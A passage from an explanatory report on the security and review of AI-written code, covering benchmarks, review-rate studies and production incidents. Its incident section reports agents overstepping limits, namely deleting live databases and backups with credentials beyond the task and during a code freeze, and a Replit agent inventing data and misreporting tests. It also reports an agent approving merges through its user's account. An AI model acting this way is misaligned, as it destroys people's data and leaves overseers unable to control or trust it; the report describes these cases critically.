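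The more recent *Last Secure Code Benchmark* found that agents completed fewer tasks when they had to write more code at once, but their code was no less secure. Agents that avoided a flaw at one scale also rarely avoided it at the other two scales tested. A developer who has seen a tool handle a weakness correctly in one function therefore can't assume that it will do the same across a whole feature.

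Results on self-contained tasks vary widely. Patir and colleagues gave ten models 307 tasks described only in ordinary language, with no existing code to work from. The strongest model produced correct and secure code for fewer than 15% of the tasks in each of three programming languages. Without the security tests, the highest score in Python was about 39%. Many programs failed because they didn't return results in the expected form, so the tests were probably stricter than a developer trying out a script would be.

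By contrast, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working code in 94.2% of attempts at the 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, and about 92% of the working code was also secure. The model is newer than those tested on SusVibes and the tasks are different, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the difference in scores. Still, the result suggests that a current model given a clear specification can do far better than the SusVibes scores imply.

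Larger changes in real repositories leave more room for mistakes. In Kraishan's sample, Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 to 96 for the other groups, and 9.5% of them had a suspicious pattern, about twice the human rate. The number of patterns per line differed only slightly between Claude Code and people. Among pull requests of similar size, agents differed from people only in the largest ones, where agents had fewer patterns per line. That comparison doesn't show whether small changes are safer than large ones.

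If every line had the same chance of being wrong, a small change would be safer because it has fewer lines. With an invented rate of one serious fault in 10,000 lines, a 10-line change would have a 0.1% chance of a fault and a 500-line change about 4.9%. But the 10-line change would also take about a fiftieth of the time to read. Since risk and reading time shrink together, small size alone is no reason to skip reading a change under the expected-loss rule.

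The fault rate of throwaway code is unknown because the published breakdowns by type of work don't isolate it. Liu and colleagues divide problems by language and tool, but not by the size or purpose of the change. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, separate fixes from new features, but only to compare how soon people modify agent and human code of each type. None of these researchers recorded whether the author thought a change was unimportant or meant to delete it. Liu and colleagues, like Kraishan, also kept only repositories with at least 100 or so GitHub stars, which excludes most personal scripts and prototypes. Throwaway code could have a higher fault rate than merged code, because fewer people look at a prototype.

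### How long the code and its faults last

If developers soon replaced most AI code, its faults would matter less. GitClear, which sells software for analysing developers' work, reported that the share of code rewritten or undone within two weeks had risen as AI assistants spread. To test whether agent code is disposable, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. They followed each line from its merge until the end of 2025, a period of at least five months.

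In the first two weeks, people and tools modified 8.3% of the lines written by developer-supervised agents such as Copilot and Codex, 12.0% of those written by Devin, and 9.6% of those written by people. By the end of 2025, they had modified 28.0% of lines from all agents and 34.5% of lines from people. These percentages weight every pull request equally so that a few enormous ones don't dominate. When every line is weighted equally, the difference between agents and people is no longer statistically significant.

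In their follow-up, the researchers repeated the comparison in 88 ways, and almost none showed that supervised agents' code was modified sooner than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method. Xia and Miller also found no clear overall difference in how soon agent and human lines were changed or deleted, although the difference varied greatly between projects. Agents' code fared worse relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review. That link was barely statistically significant, and all the project characteristics they examined together explained 6% of the variation between projects.

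Most merged AI code therefore stays for months, about as long as human code or longer. This doesn't show that the code is good, because a line may also last when nobody has noticed that it doesn't work or when nobody uses it. The projects also merged this code deliberately, so its survival is weak evidence of what happens to scripts that stay on a laptop. But a developer who merges a prototype expecting it to be replaced soon will usually be wrong.

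Many faults also persist. Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%), so it seems that most problems that disappear do so early and the rest tend to stay. Some may have disappeared only because someone deleted the surrounding code. Others may never have reached the main codebase, since the researchers also examined unmerged work.

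Individual cases also varied in how long the problem lasted. In one project, a developer removed an unused variable the day after Claude had added it. In Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, Devin passed a variable that didn't exist, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line, and the bug was fixed after 42 days. In a third project, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever if the other server didn't answer. The request was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

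Insecure code left in a project can also make the code that agents add later less secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 on adding server code to projects that already contained either secure or insecure code. Compared with writing the same code alone, the agents produced secure, working code less often beside insecure code and more often beside secure code. On C and C++ tasks, which were also used to test Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, every agent did worse beside insecure code. If someone merges a prototype of the shop's order page without the ownership check, the next page an agent builds beside it is more likely to be insecure too.

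## Who reviews AI-written changes before they are merged?

A colleague who reviews the change might notice the missing ownership check on the shop's order page before the page goes live, even if the tests pass and the author has overlooked it. But in a large sample of agent-written pull requests from public GitHub projects, nearly all from 2025, 84% had no recorded review from a person.

### What the public records contain

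That figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, in which Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. They found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI tools. They then compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the repositories that had both.

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
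|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Among reviewed: only AI reviewers | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Among reviewed: only human reviewers | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Among reviewed: both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Any recorded human review, among all | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing agents' work about as often as in reviewing each other's, so the 61% figure doesn't show that maintainers are more willing to let agents' code through unread. But human-only review was about a third as common for agent-written code, and 26% of people's comments on that code were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing style check, compared with under 2% for human-written code. The other comments weren't all criticism of the code, since they included remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good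 to me").

Comment counts can therefore overstate how much people review AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones, and interpreted this as more active reviewing. But AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' work in the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, so the extra comments may only reflect more automated review.

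The share of agent-written pull requests with no recorded review was 61% overall but 29% in the shared repositories, because review rates differ so much between projects. Outside the shared repositories, it was 74%. A few projects also have a large effect on the overall figure. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the same dataset, found that 22 of the 2,807 repositories supplied half of the pull requests, and one supplied 8,913. If none of those 8,913 had a recorded review, the share without one in the other repositories combined would be 47%.

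The data are also getting old, since about 95% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes data from a longer period, in which the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. It seems to define human review more broadly than Duma and colleagues, who found no recorded human review for 69% of human-written pull requests, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

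In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if those developers count as reviewers, but less if they count as authors.

### What a missing review does and doesn't show

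Someone may have read a change even if no review is recorded. A maintainer can read it without commenting, and the developer may have read the code in the agent's interface before opening the pull request. But a colleague who later wants to build on the code has no evidence that anyone read it.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent-written pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those that drew a response took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is long enough to read a forty-line function, but hardly enough for several hundred lines, unless someone had read them before the pull request was opened.

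Often the person who submitted the change was the only one involved. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human-written ones.

The amount of visible checking seems to depend on the tool. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged agent-written pull requests and found that 79% showed no exchange of feedback and no reviewer edits. People had visibly stepped in on 29 of the 49 from Copilot but only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Maintainers typically assign Copilot an issue and first see its work as a pull request, so any discussion takes place there. Developers invoke Codex directly and may finish checking its code before they open a pull request. Codex wrote about 65% of the pull requests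 in the dataset, so part of the 61% may reflect where its users check code rather than whether they do.

A recorded approval doesn't prove that anybody read the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis software startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main codebase needed an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automated updates of outside packages, all 263 merges up to 16 October had one. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it decided itself, but nobody recorded which.

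The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, but AI was involved there too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review before the engineer checked their findings and made the decision. The engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". The engineer also approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a related fault. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both merged without the fix. The company is tiny and Manji was studying his own process, so the 27% figure can't be generalized to other firms, but the same gap can occur wherever agents act through their users' accounts.

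### Does review get deeper when more is at stake?

Reviewers seem to pay more attention to sensitive changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* compared 1,130 agent-written pull requests that concerned security with 30,154 that didn't. The security-related ones stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, compared with about 7 minutes for the rest. They also received an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0.

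But the security changes were much larger, touching about twice as many files. Among small and medium pull requests, projects merged about 86% of the security changes and 84% of the others, and both kinds closed within minutes. The two kinds differed only among large pull requests, where security changes stayed open for 16.5 hours, compared with 5.7 for the others, and projects merged 53% of them, compared with 60%.

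The study counted a change as small if its description had fewer than 36 words, so some of these may have been long changes with short explanations. Time to close also includes time spent waiting, not just reviewing. Still, these results are worrying for one-word faults like the one on the shop's staff page, because a change like that needs only a sentence of explanation, and reviewers don't seem to have slowed down for short security changes.

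Security changes to settings and compliance files also closed quickly, in a median of 52 minutes, compared with almost 10 hours for new security features. A minority of these configuration changes stayed open so long that the type had the highest average time to close, so reviewers may pick out a few for close attention.

Mistakes in settings can do as much damage as mistakes in program code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines the files that define a system's servers, databases and permissions. Agents broadened permissions in about 24% of the changes that extended existing infrastructure, and roughly a quarter of their migrations and removals could destroy stored data. Projects merged most kinds of agent change about as often as human ones when the pull request didn't disclose the agent's involvement, but 6 to 12 percentage points less often when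 it did. The type of change didn't explain that difference, so some reviewers may be reacting to the disclosure itself.

Documentation and test changes are harder to assess because their labels are unreliable. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026), 29% of agents' documentation-related pull requests changed no documentation, compared with 17% of people's, and fewer than half changed only documentation. A team that merged everything labelled as documentation without review would therefore merge a good deal of unread code. In the infrastructure study's manual checks, too, only 7 of 20 documentation pull requests and 7 of 20 test pull requests had the right label. The labels were often wrong because the documentation or tests came with new features.

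Reviewers' own statements are the best evidence for these types. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. It asked how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if the automated tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

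| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |
| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

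Reviewers say they are far stricter with security code than with documentation, whoever wrote it. The gap between the two columns is probably exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on a human explanation. Restructuring shows the biggest drop, which makes sense if respondents doubt that passing tests prove the code's behavior is unchanged. Not all respondents are relaxed about tests. One used to skim AI-written tests but now examines them especially closely, because they can raise coverage without checking anything useful.

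These answers, like those authors gave about their own checking, describe more careful checking than the records show. The comparison is loose because respondents were answering about imagined changes and the records cover real ones. But nearly all respondents say they would treat a briefly described security change differently from other small changes, and the records give no sign that reviewers did.

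### Does expecting a review make authors check less?

DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams perform, found that developers who think their organisation's code review and automated testing are rigorous tend to trust generative AI more (Storer, DeBellis and colleagues, 2024, *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence*). The researchers think this is probably because developers expect these safeguards to catch an AI tool's errors before they reach production.

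The link is a correlation, and well-run teams may have both better reviews and better experiences with AI. Developers who trust a tool more may also still check its code just as carefully. Storer and colleagues present the finding as good news and advise companies to strengthen review partly so that developers will use AI more, which suits Google because it sells AI tools.

Relying on a later reviewer can be sensible. At the shop's 5% defect rate, a $50 check that catches 60% of defects is worthwhile if a defect would cost more than $1,667 and nobody else will review the change. If a colleague is certain to review it and will also catch 60% of any defects that remain, the author's check prevents only 40% as much loss, and the threshold rises to about $4,167. An author can then reasonably send a change straight to the colleague if a defect would cost $4,000, but the refund function, at $50,000,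 is still worth checking first.

But the colleague can reason the same way. If the colleague assumes that the author has already checked the $4,000 change, a $50 review seems to save only $48, so it isn't worth doing. If they both skip it, the expected loss is $200. If either one had checked, the total cost would have been $130, including $50 for the review.

The author's saving also depends heavily on whether the review happens. For the $4,000 change, the author should skip the check only if they are at least 97% sure that the colleague will read the code. In the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, people left a review on about 30% of agent-written pull requests. If the chance of a real review is only 30%, the threshold for checking rises from $1,667 to just $2,033. Some of those reviews were only a word of thanks or an instruction to an agent, so even 30% may be too high.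 The chance could be much higher on a team that enforces careful review.

Expecting a review can also make authors more careful. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) said that knowing colleagues would read their code motivated them to meet those colleagues' standards. This motive depends on a colleague reading the code and connecting it with the author, so it is probably weaker when an AI tool does the reviewing or when the author can blame the agent for a mistake. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyses writing by practitioners, some of whom similarly argue that authors take more care on teams that refuse "the AI did it" as an excuse.

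The closest experiment on shared responsibility took place at Meta, where an author can ask a whole team for a review and each member may then assume that somebody else will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a spring 2023 trial with 12,500 authors. For half of them, the system assigned the review to one person whenever the author had named only a team. Meta later did the same for all such changes. Meta wanted reviews done sooner, so the trial is better evidence that a named reviewer will respond than that they will read closely.

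There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on whether expecting a colleague's review affects how much of an AI-written change authors read before submitting it. Researchers could test this by telling some authors that a colleague will review their change and others that it will merge as soon as the tests pass, then recording how much each group reads.

### Who bears the cost of review?

Authors who don't check AI-written changes may leave that work to reviewers. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers call the burden on reviewers "reviewability debt". It builds up when a pull request looks finished but doesn't explain why the change is needed, how it was tested or who will maintain it. In 43% of the 128 usable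 answers about unequal effort, respondents described doing debugging or validation that the submitter had not done. One thought it unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Many respondents said they refuse to take on this work. About two thirds wanted the tests to pass before they began reviewing an AI-written change, and 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. If a change had a vague, generic description, 65% would postpone or skip the review, and 51% would do the same for a very large change that hadn't been split into parts. If reviewers do behave this way, authors can't count on them to make up for a missing check and have a reason to do it themselves.

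The survey doesn't measure how often reviewers follow these rules. It asked about situations such as low-effort submissions from newcomers, which may have invited strict answers, and people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. Many respondents came through public open-source projects, where a maintainer can ignore a stranger's pull request more easily than a reviewer can ignore one from a colleague with a deadline.

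Reviewers may scrutinize AI-written code less as they gain experience reviewing it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, almost all in 2025. These reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. They also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. They weren't simply becoming more lenient overall, because in the same repositories the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

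The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less closely after approving many changes without trouble. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but comment as much as before. That argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The agents were improving during the period, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. Workload may also have contributed, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

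Yu and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with the rise in human review between mid-2025 and early 2026, because more pull requests could be getting a review while each review becomes lighter. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* expect this, and say that reviewers with too much to read start to skim, especially when the code looks polished.

The two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the diff alone had added little. In one case, an engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. Reviewers who skim would skip this testing, which takes longer than approving a change and is harder to fit in when the review queue is long.

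## How do low-stakes changes cause production failures?

Reviewers can slow down only for changes that look dangerous to them, and some harmful changes don't. Work that its author thought unimportant can damage a live system by at least five routes:

- Someone puts a prototype into real use without checking it again.
- A small edit touches something powerful, such as a build script, a configuration file, an outside package or a permission.
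- A tool carries out a casual task while it holds the keys to the live system.
- Someone copies throwaway code to a place its author never considered.
- Many minor edits add up to a system that nobody understands.

Some of these routes involve no pull request, so even a careful reviewer would never see the mistake.

### Throwaway code before AI

All five routes are older than AI coding tools. In *Big Ball of Mud* (1997), Foote and Yoder described programs that have no planned structure because people kept adding whatever solved that day's problem. They traced some of these programs to throwaway code. A programmer who needs a quick fix or a demonstration writes something crude and means to replace it. But the crude version works, other problems become more urgent, and nobody wants to pay for a week spent writing a replacement that does the same job, so the crude version stays in use.

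One example in *Big Ball of Mud* is the online registration system for the paper's own conference series. It began in 1995 as an experiment assembled from web pages, borrowed demonstration code and scripts, and two years later it was still essentially the same collection. Kampe, in *Big Ball of Mud (Digest)*, calls the paper's tone satirical but says the problems it describes are real. The paper explains how temporary code survives but doesn't measure how often.

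Ranjith Purushothaman and Dewayne Perry (2005) studied the change history of software for telephone exchanges and estimated that a one-line change had a less than 4% chance of introducing a fault. At 4%, a $50 check that finds 60% of faults is worthwhile if a fault would cost more than about $2,100. Reading one line should cost much less than $50, and at $5 the threshold falls to about $210. But a line that controls something elsewhere may take an afternoon to understand. The estimate comes from human-written code in one large system, so it's only a rough guide to AI-written lines in other projects.

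### What cheap generation changes

In Foote and Yoder's account, temporary code stays partly because rewriting it is a lot of work. AI tools make rewriting less work, so a team can now delete the prototype and generate a proper version, as it always meant to. That is easiest before anyone depends on the prototype. Later, users have data in it, other programs read its output, and somebody has to find out which of its quirks people rely on. This still takes people's time, even if a tool can rewrite the code in minutes.

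AI-generated code takes less effort to produce, so people also build more prototypes, including the dashboards and small tools that Anthropic's staff said they would never have built by hand. Suppose a team used to write 20 throwaway scripts a year and promoted one to production, which somebody would probably remember to recheck. If it now writes 200 and promotes the same share, it promotes ten. If the team still remembers to recheck only one, it catches 10% of its promotions, far below the roughly 40% needed to justify waiting to check in the earlier arithmetic.

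Prototypes have also become harder to recognise. A demonstration built by hand in an afternoon usually had missing pages and ugly buttons, so colleagues knew not to rely on it. An AI tool can give the same experiment a login screen and tidy menus. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), an article about AI tools that mass-produce apps, describes apps that look like products but are closer to half-finished experiments. People can't tell from the pages whether the app protects its data.

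The programmer who wrote the kind of throwaway code Foote and Yoder describe at least knew how it worked. When a developer accepts AI-generated code unread, nobody on the team has ever understood it, so the person who promotes it to production has no one to ask.

### A prototype gets real users

Promotion may involve no change to the code. Suppose the online shop's sales dashboard shows invented data to three colleagues and has no login page. A manager asks to see last month's orders, so the developer loads the real orders. From then on, anyone who finds the dashboard's web address can read customers' names. Since nobody edited the program, no tests ran and no colleague received a review request.

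Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows the harm a missing check can do once the public starts using a site. It became popular in January 2026, and its founder said on X that he hadn't written a single line of its code. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service that gives each website a public key. Anyone can find the key in the site's pages, which is normally safe because rules on each table decide which rows a visitor may see. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that Moltbook's tables lacked these rules, so the key gave access to nearly all the data.

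Wiz found the key within minutes by browsing like an ordinary visitor. The key gave access to 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained users' keys for OpenAI's services. Visitors could also edit any post. The site would have worked the same for users with or without the rules, so trying it out would not have revealed the problem.

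Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January, and Moltbook finished the repairs about three hours later, after four rounds of fixes. The first fix hid some of the tables, but strangers could still change posts. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and reported no theft. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, also found the flaw, so others could have too.

Moltbook's founder announced that AI wrote the app's code and that he wrote none himself, but he may have read some. Gal Nagli of Wiz said the app had "zero human touch", according to Fortune (2026). The founder presented Moltbook as a real product, so he didn't consider it throwaway. It still resembles a prototype promoted to production, because it went from generated code to public use without anyone checking who could read the database.

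The same omission affected many apps built on Lovable, a service that generates websites from descriptions in ordinary language. According to an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), strangers could read or change the databases of sites that Lovable had generated, because the access rules were insufficient. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Customers often choose Lovable because they can't program, and they may not have known that the rules existed.

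Several groups have scanned the web for apps like these.

| What researchers scanned | Reported by | Examined | Exposed private data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable apps, 2025 | A social media post quoted by Intruder | 1,645 | 170 | 10.3% |
| Lovable apps, 2026 | Ganglani | 159,041 | About 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Public pages and apps from several AI and low-code platforms, 2026 | wiwi | About 380,000 | About 5,000 | 1.3% |

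*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the larger Lovable scan and reports that the exposed material included passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. The Israeli security company RedAccess ran the scan of several platforms, and its chief executive said the apps were public by default. The falling shares don't prove that the apps became safer, because the researchers looked for different things and only the first two scans covered the same platform.

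In another case, the apps' sharing settings caused the failure, not their code. *Grok Build*, a page by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, reports that visitors did not need to log in to open more than 35,000 apps made with the coding tool Grok Build, and that many of the apps held customer data.

The scans didn't record what the builders intended. Some of the exposed apps may have been experiments into which someone later typed real names, and others may have been finished products from the start. The missing rules aren't unique to AI either. Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, describes a similar omission in *Voluntary Undertaking by Stepup (Sup) Pte Ltd*. In June 2025, someone copied the details of about 607 people from the company's unprotected tables and posted them in its Discord channel. The regulator blamed the configuration of the database.

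### A small edit reaches something powerful

A small change gives a reviewer little to read, but it can still have large effects. A few lines in the script that publishes a program can affect everyone who installs the program. If a fault could cause a $1 million loss, a $50 check that finds 60% of faults is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above about 1 in 12,000.

The best-documented case involves Nx, a tool that JavaScript programmers use to build their software. On 21 August 2025, the Nx team merged a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically, to check that pull request titles followed the project's format. The change was routine housekeeping, but anyone can open a pull request on a public project, and the workflow handled titles in a way that let an outsider run commands. It also ran with permission to change the project's files.

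*S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem, explains that two older settings made the flaw worse. GitHub stopped giving such scripts write access by default in February 2023, but only for new projects, so Nx still had the old default. The team had also allowed its publishing workflow to be started by hand, which meant that another script could start it too. An attacker used the title check to start the workflow and stole the key used to release Nx to the public.

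According to the team's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), someone warned on X six hours after the merge that the new workflow was unsafe. The team noticed the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main codebase 28 minutes later, after what it calls "a cursory review". It thought the danger was small because the title check had no access to passwords or keys, but the check could start a script that did. The team had found the defect and still underestimated L, the loss it could cause.

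On 26 August, the attacker published altered versions of Nx that searched people's computers for passwords and keys and posted them publicly. Strumpflohner says the versions were available for four hours and that Nx is installed about 6 million times a week. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and roughly 20,000 leaked files.

Some victims didn't use Nx in any of their projects. An extension for a popular code editor installed the latest version of Nx only to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the altered code. The advisory doesn't describe this check as malicious, but it is another trivial feature that did more than it needed to.

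Strumpflohner says that every Nx pull request needs approval from at least one designated owner, but acknowledges that reviews can miss important parts. The fault was hard to see from the new lines alone because their danger depended on a GitHub permissions rule, an old project setting and a second script.

AI probably wrote the workflow, but the Nx team hasn't confirmed it. Snyk, which sells security tools, says in *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) that the code "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code". A personal blog post, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, says that the pull request had a label saying so. The team's post-mortem and advisory don't mention who or what wrote the code. The label doesn't show how closely the author read the code, and people make this kind of mistake without AI. Snyk compares the attack to the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics,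 another open-source project, which also exploited a faulty GitHub workflow.

### A casual task runs with live credentials

A coding agent can damage a live system without writing faulty code if it holds a credential for that system, such as a password or an access key. It can then do anything the credential allows, even if the developer expects it to do only what the task describes. A request to tidy up some test data is harmless if the agent can reach only a test database, but very dangerous if it can also reach the real one.

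In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps. Nine days into what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment, the agent deleted the app's database of executive contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes were allowed, but nothing enforced it. He also alleged that the agent had invented data to hide bugs and had misreported its tests, so he could not rely on its reports to check its work.

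According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. An article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery and says the episode was not a catastrophic software failure.

Masad acknowledged that a Replit agent "in development" had deleted production data, and he called the deletion unacceptable. He also announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically. The agent made the mistake, but the platform had let work on an unfinished app reach the production data.

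Two later incidents in 2026 were similar, though the evidence is weaker. In April, a Cursor agent running a Claude Opus model was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a live access key in the codebase and used it to delete the production database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Neither article is a post-mortem, and the details about the key are unconfirmed. If the deletion did take nine seconds, nobody watching could have stopped it once it had begun.

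In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame' is how an AI reported its mistake"). The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

The losses in these three cases depended heavily on the backups. Lemkin got his data back, the second developer recovered some of their own, and the PocketOS agent deleted the backups too. Developers usually think of a task as small because it involves little work, and may not have considered whether the backups would survive a mistake.

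Code that runs once can also do permanent damage when it uses live data. Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses while sending marketing emails. The emails went out in batches of 1,000, according to details that Singapore's privacy regulator published on 21 September 2026 (Chee, 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*). The batches suggest that customers could see the other addresses in their batch. If so, a test email to ten colleagues would probably have revealed the mistake.

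Chee adds that it was the company's first use of an AI tool and that the regulator found no evidence of further misuse. Nobody can take back a marketing email once customers have received it, even though sending one looks like a low-stakes job, much like the online shop's weekly discount email.

The Straits Times attributed the breach to a bad AI prompt. Jungco (2026), in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails*, says the company deployed AI-generated code without adequate testing. Both can be true, but a bad prompt does much less harm if someone tests the code before using it on 95,000 people.

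### Copies outlive the original

Throwaway code often gets copied beyond where it was first used. A developer pastes a script into another project, a colleague forks a prototype, or a company server keeps an old version after the author updates the one on their laptop. People who use a copy usually don't know that nobody checked the code, and fixing or deleting the original doesn't change the copies.

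The Nx team removed its faulty title-check workflow from the main codebase on 22 August, but the workflow remained in older branches, which are parallel copies of the code where people work before merging. On 24 August, the attacker directed a pull request at one of these branches, and GitHub ran the old workflow. The team worked out what had happened only on 27 August, nearly five days after the removal, and then needed 24 minutes to clear the workflow from the remaining branches.

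Copying also makes a check more valuable. If a developer copies a script into ten places and a defect would cost the same in each, one check of the original protects all ten. If the script has a 5% chance of a defect, a $50 check that finds 60% of defects is worthwhile once a defect would cost about $167 per copy, a tenth of the earlier threshold. But the check must happen before anyone copies the script, when its developer may have no sign that anyone will.

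AI tools can spread a fault without anyone copying code. When a service generates thousands of apps from similar instructions, the same omission can appear in many of them, as the Lovable scans suggest. Nagli told Fortune that Wiz had found the same exposure as Moltbook's in many other vibe-coded apps. An engineer who finds a fault in copied code can search for the same text elsewhere, but generated versions of the fault may be worded differently and belong to people who have never met. Within a single project, insecure code can also make agents' later additions less secure, as happened in the tests of code written beside insecure examples.

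Generating new code with an AI tool instead of pasting an old script may avoid copying a fault from that script. But the new code can have a fault of its own, and a team that generates the same function five times has five versions to check.

### Minor edits add up

Foote and Yoder used the term "piecemeal growth" for building a system through a long series of local changes. They saw some value in it because it lets people respond to needs that nobody foresaw. The danger is that each change makes sense alone while the whole becomes harder to understand.

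Suppose the online shop adds 30 small pricing rules over a year, including a discount for repeat customers, free delivery above $40 and a refund for damaged orders. An agent writes each one in a few minutes, with a test, and a developer glances at the result. Then a repeat customer returns a damaged order and is refunded the full price instead of the discounted price they paid. Each diff is correct on its own, but the two rules conflict when combined. Thirty rules form 435 pairs, and a thirty-first adds 30 more, which a reviewer can't check by reading only the new rule.

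No published incident report clearly traces a failure to a gradual loss of understanding of the code. Investigators usually look for the last change before the failure, and this kind of loss can't be tied to a single date or pull request. It could therefore be common without appearing in any list of causes.

The nearest documented case is an outage of Amazon's retail website in early 2026. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that its systems let the resulting error spread further than it should have. Amazon doesn't say that its engineers no longer understood the system, but this engineer relied on the tool to explain it.

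Agents can also help with this problem. They can read an entire codebase faster than a person can and, when asked, test how its rules interact. This makes it easier for a team to recover its understanding of the system when needed, but the team may not know which part it has misunderstood until that part fails.

### What incident reports can't show

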